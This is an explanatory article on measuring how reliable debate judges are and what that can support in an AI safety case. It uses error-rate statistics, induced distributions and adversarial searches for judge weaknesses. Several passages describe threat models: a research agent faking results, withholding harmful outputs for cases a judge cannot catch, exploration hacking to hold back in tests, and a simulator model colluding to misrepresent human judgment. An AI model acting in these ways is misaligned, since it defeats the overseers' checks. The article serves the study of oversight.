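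Without robustness or a special kind of oracle, efficient checking has a proven limit. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove that no short proof system can verify all computations that query a random oracle, whose answers nobody can predict without asking. This holds even if the checker can question the AI and the AI has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to examine every answer.

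The warehouse total is this kind of computation, because a single false addition makes it wrong. If a record of a thousand additions contains one false step, 40 random checks have only a 4% chance of finding it. An honest critic can find it in about ten rounds.

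## What judge tests can support in a safety argument

A developer who relies on debate has to convince other people that the resulting system is safe. One way is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, replacing one to two weeks of human labour. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

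### Four claims about a debate-trained agent

The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
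4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The judge matters most to the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that those answers are mostly true. The answers will be mostly true only if the judge rewards correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions.

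The second claim therefore depends on the two limits on systematic error, one for people and one for the model that simulates them. The two errors can add up, so if people are wrong on 2% of steps and the model differs from them on 3%, the model could be wrong on as many as 5%.

Trial debates could provide evidence for the first limit. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, although accuracy there may not carry over to other subjects. Where there are no known answers, they can check whether verdicts look reasonable and avoid familiar biases, but this misses unidentified biases. The main worry about the simulation is that the model might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The developer might use tests of the model's ability to deceive to argue that it isn't capable of this.

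Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case and do not think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

### Where the average error rate enters

The share ε′ is an average over the agent's answers, while a judge test usually measures an average over steps, and the two can be very different. For example, a judge might accept one kind of false step that makes up only 0.2% of natural steps. If the agent can build a false answer on such a step in 30% of its tasks, training may reward it for lying in all of those tasks.

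The fourth claim uses ε to estimate how many bad actions the agent could take before the next reset. Buhl and colleagues assume that effective sabotage takes at least *Z* bad actions. In an invented case, the agent takes *n* = 2,000 actions per run, ε is 0.1% and *Z* is 10, so the developer expects two bad actions per run. If errors are independent, ten or more will occur in about one run in 20,000. But if they come in batches of ten, one run in five will contain a full batch, with the same average. All that the average guarantees is

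P(at least *Z* bad actions) ≤ *n*ε / *Z*

which here is 20%. Systematic errors are likely to come in batches, because a misunderstanding that lets one false claim through will let similar ones through too. Buhl and colleagues also allow for an agent that deliberately saves its harmful outputs for cases the judge can't catch, so the developer can't simply assume independence.

The same problem affects the final check on the agent's paper. The developer holds several debates about the paper and uses it only if the judge finds it true in every one. If a false paper has an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. But five debates are no better than one if the judge misunderstands the same point every time.

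### When an average is enough

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, *k* the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, and *T* the total number of decisions. Christiano argues that with a perfect training reward, the total loss compared with an aligned system should grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision should shrink over time.

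A judge who makes systematic errors does not provide a perfect reward. Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound with a second term, which up to a constant factor is

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

With ρ = 1, *k* = 10, ε′ = 1% and the constant set to 1, both terms equal 10,000 after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first term is 100,000 and the second is a million. Retraining limits the first term by adapting the system to new situations, but it does not reduce the second, because the same judge keeps rewarding the same mistakes.

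An average is therefore enough when the developer can tolerate the second term. If each mistake by a research assistant wastes an hour of computing time, one mistake in a hundred may be acceptable. But Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in many small ways, none of which humans understand. To correct errors in time, the developer needs evidence of them besides the judge's verdict, such as a failed attempt to replicate an experiment.

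In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can be enough to cause serious harm, such as when an agent decides whether to give another system access to the internet. The fourth claim then fails by definition, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. An error rate of one in a million gives little reassurance if the agent can recognise the one case in which an error would succeed.

Buhl and colleagues have two tentative ideas for extending their case to such settings. The developer could run debates on many candidate actions before the agent takes any, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Methods for finding situations in which a model behaves badly might also help the developer prepare it for deployment. They also raise the possibility that human errors are rarer where the consequences are worse.

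### What 300 correct verdicts show

A simple test draws steps at random, has both sides argue about each one, and compares the judge's verdict with a known answer. Suppose he gets all 300 right. If his true error rate were 1%, this would happen only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After *n* independent verdicts with no errors, the 95% upper limit on his error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. For 300 verdicts with no errors, the limit is 0.99%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut 3/*n*, which gives 1%. If the judge makes three errors, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

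The result applies only to the mix of steps that the researchers sampled. A judge might err on only one type of step, which makes up 0.2% of the natural distribution, and get those steps wrong 90% of the time. He would still pass a 300-step test without an error 58% of the time, but a debater that always steered the debate to that type of step would win 90% of its debates. The *k*-times bound could extend the 1% limit to another distribution, but only if the developer knew how far debaters could shift the mix.

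The steps must also be independent. If the 300 steps come from 30 debates, and a judge who misunderstands one step in a debate tends to misunderstand the others, the test may provide little more information than 30 independent verdicts, which would put the limit close to 10%.

A judge can also score highly while rarely catching lies. If 99% of the sampled steps are true, a judge who accepts everything is right 99% of the time. A sample of 300 would contain about three false steps, and even catching all three is compatible with missing up to 63% of lies. To measure how well a judge catches lies, researchers need to sample many false steps.

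A test with many false steps may overstate a judge's accuracy by keeping him alert. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, notes that people checking AI systems may struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine. Researchers could therefore hide false steps among a long run of true ones, although this would require many more verdicts from the judge.

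Testing each type of step separately would expose some of these weaknesses. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/*n* rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In a random sample of 300 steps, a type with a 2% share appears only about six times, and even if the judge gets all six right, the upper limit on the error rate for that type is 39%. Getting that limit below 1% for each of ten types takes about 3,000 verdicts, all correct, or about 5,300 if the developer wants 95% confidence that all ten limits hold at once. A debater can still exploit a weakness within a type, such as one misleading wording of an otherwise easy question.

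### When the debaters change

A more relevant test would use steps from the induced distribution. If researchers sample 300 of these steps and the judge makes no errors, the 1% limit applies to debates only while the debaters and the mix of topics stay the same.

Training can change the mix of steps quickly. Suppose the judge always errs on a type of step that makes up 0.1% of steps when he is tested. He has a 74% chance of passing the test. If winning makes the debaters use this type 10% more often after each update, its share reaches almost 12% after 50 updates.

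This is a problem for the safety case because the agent keeps training during deployment. Updates meant to keep its error rate stable can also move debates towards steps that nobody has tested. Freezing the debaters would slow this change, but new topics would still alter the mix of steps, and the agent would no longer adapt to those topics.

Repeating the test can restore the limit on the judge's error rate for the current debaters. In a low-stakes setting, this may be enough, since the developer can stop or retrain the system before the errors made between tests add up to much. But 50 tests of 300 steps need 15,000 reliable answers, and each result applies only to the debaters in that test. A judge whose error rate stayed at 1% would still pass about one test in 20 without an error, so a developer who keeps changing the system until the judge passes may be selecting a lucky result.

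Repeated tests also cannot rule out that a debater is holding back. Buhl and colleagues are concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. If a model did this in tests, the distribution it induced there could look safer than the one it would produce later.

Some results may stop holding as AI systems improve. In the earlier experiments that Recchia and colleagues re-examined, judges probably benefited from knowing things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more.

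### Rewarding debaters for finding judge errors

In adversarial testing, researchers reward debaters for making the judge err instead of waiting for errors to appear in a sample. If a debater finds a false step that new judges also accept after an honest reply, the weakness is real, even if that step is rare in ordinary debates. Researchers at OpenAI found the tactic of shifting definitions in experiments where people argued dishonestly and tried to win.

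A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that the judge has a weakness a later debater could exploit. If their search would find an existing weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one just 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

The search is more informative if the searcher resembles the later debater in skill, number of attempts and freedom to choose the disputed step. People arguing for an afternoon are a poor match for a model that has trained on thousands of verdicts. An earlier version of the same model is a better match, but it may miss arguments that a later version will find. The DeepMind critic, for example, learned tricks during training that it did not use at the start.

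Researchers could estimate how well a search finds judges' weaknesses by planting some. They could train several model judges to accept particular kinds of false step, then count how many of these weaknesses the searchers find without being told about them. If the searchers find 16 out of 20, they probably find most weaknesses of that sort. But weaknesses that arise naturally may be harder to find, and human judges may have different ones.

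The searcher might also hold back. Buhl and colleagues propose checking for this in debate training by keeping one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that it was not holding back. Researchers testing a judge could also train the dishonest debater for longer while keeping the honest debater and the judge fixed. If the dishonest debater's win rate rises sharply, the earlier search had stopped too soon or the model had been holding back, but if the rate stays flat, the model may still be avoiding its best arguments.

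### Tests with known flaws

All of these tests require someone who knows the right answer. The FindTheFlaws datasets by Recchia and colleagues provide expert labels of errors in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban.

The labels let researchers test whether a judge finds the actual error as well as whether he rejects the solution. For the table, a model decided whether each description of an error matched the expert record. Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier.

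| Material with a known flaw | Best model tested | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but faulty reasoning | 40% | 26% |

The low human scores show how hard it is to produce a reliable answer key. Skilled programmers often disagreed about what was wrong in arguments of the last kind, so the recorded error may not be the only defensible answer, and a judge who disagrees with it is not necessarily mistaken.

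Experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items as reliable enough to use. Removing ambiguous questions makes the scores easier to interpret, but it may remove the steps that a dishonest debater would exploit, as happened in the TruthfulQA debates. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that some flaws are artificial and that models trained in debate may make different kinds of errors. A judge who catches every flaw in the collection has passed a test on a mix of flaws that is neither natural nor produced by debate training. The collection is still useful for finding types of error that a judge misses and checking whether the judge can explain correct verdicts.

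### Tasks without clear criteria

For questions that nobody has marked in advance, researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with those of an expert panel that has more time, but this will miss any mistakes the judge and panel share. If the judge is wrong on 5% of steps and the panel makes the same mistake on four-fifths of those, the test will show an error rate of only 1%.

Whole fields can share a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of those physicists would have approved a judge's belief in it. Physics eventually corrected the error through experiments and a new theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on whether an advanced AI is safe can't rely on this kind of correction, because the first clear sign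 of a mistake might be harm from a system already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much more capable one. Debate might break a safety assessment into smaller questions, but some of them would still be of this kind. The split helps if people judge the smaller questions better than the original one, and Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often they do in safety research.

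Such tasks also give a dishonest debater more chances to mislead the judge. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a system's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may miss even if they are good at catching each other's errors.

Even a judge who is right about every step may reach the wrong conclusion when the evidence is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI is not scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goal. If each paper independently halves the odds, ten reduce a 50% probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But the papers may all rely on one theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, which would make the papers worthless, the probability of scheming is still about 10%. Every paper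 could be accurate about its own experiment, so testing the judge on each paper separately would not reveal the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues say existing debate protocols don't handle this well, since they usually combine sub-claims by straightforward deduction. A judge test should therefore include whole bodies of evidence as well as single steps. To get questions with known answers, they suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts find easy, or using completed research whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. Both allow realistic tests of judgment, but only on questions that someone has already answered. They also propose a contest in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to catch them with AI help. Because the first team knows where the errors are, researchers could see which kinds reviewers miss.

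### What to report beside the mean

A developer could report several results for the same judge, as in this invented example. All the verdicts come after an honest reply.

| Steps tested | Errors | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 300 natural steps | 0 | Error below 1% on ordinary steps |
| 300 steps from the current debaters | 6 | Error below about 4% in current debates |
| 100 false steps from the current debaters | 12 | The judge misses about one lie in eight |
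| 100 steps of one type, chosen before the test | 9 | Error below about 15% on that type |
| 100 verdicts by new judges on steps found by search | 35 | A confirmed weakness |

The report should identify the version of the debaters that produced the induced distribution and the topics they argued about. It should describe who carried out the search, how many attempts they made, and whether they could choose how to split the claim. It should also include how often new judges repeated the same error and how often experts disagreed about the right answer. If the experts disagreed on 5% of steps, a measured error rate of 1% is much less certain than the sample size suggests.

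Which figure matters most depends on the stakes. If current debaters reach the steps found by search in only one debate in 500, a 35% error rate on those steps adds 0.07 percentage points to the average error rate. A developer might accept that for work whose mistakes are easy to correct, while monitoring whether debaters start to reach those steps more often. If one wrong verdict could do irreversible harm, the 35% figure matters more, because a debater that can choose when to use one of those steps has about a one-in-three chance of success.
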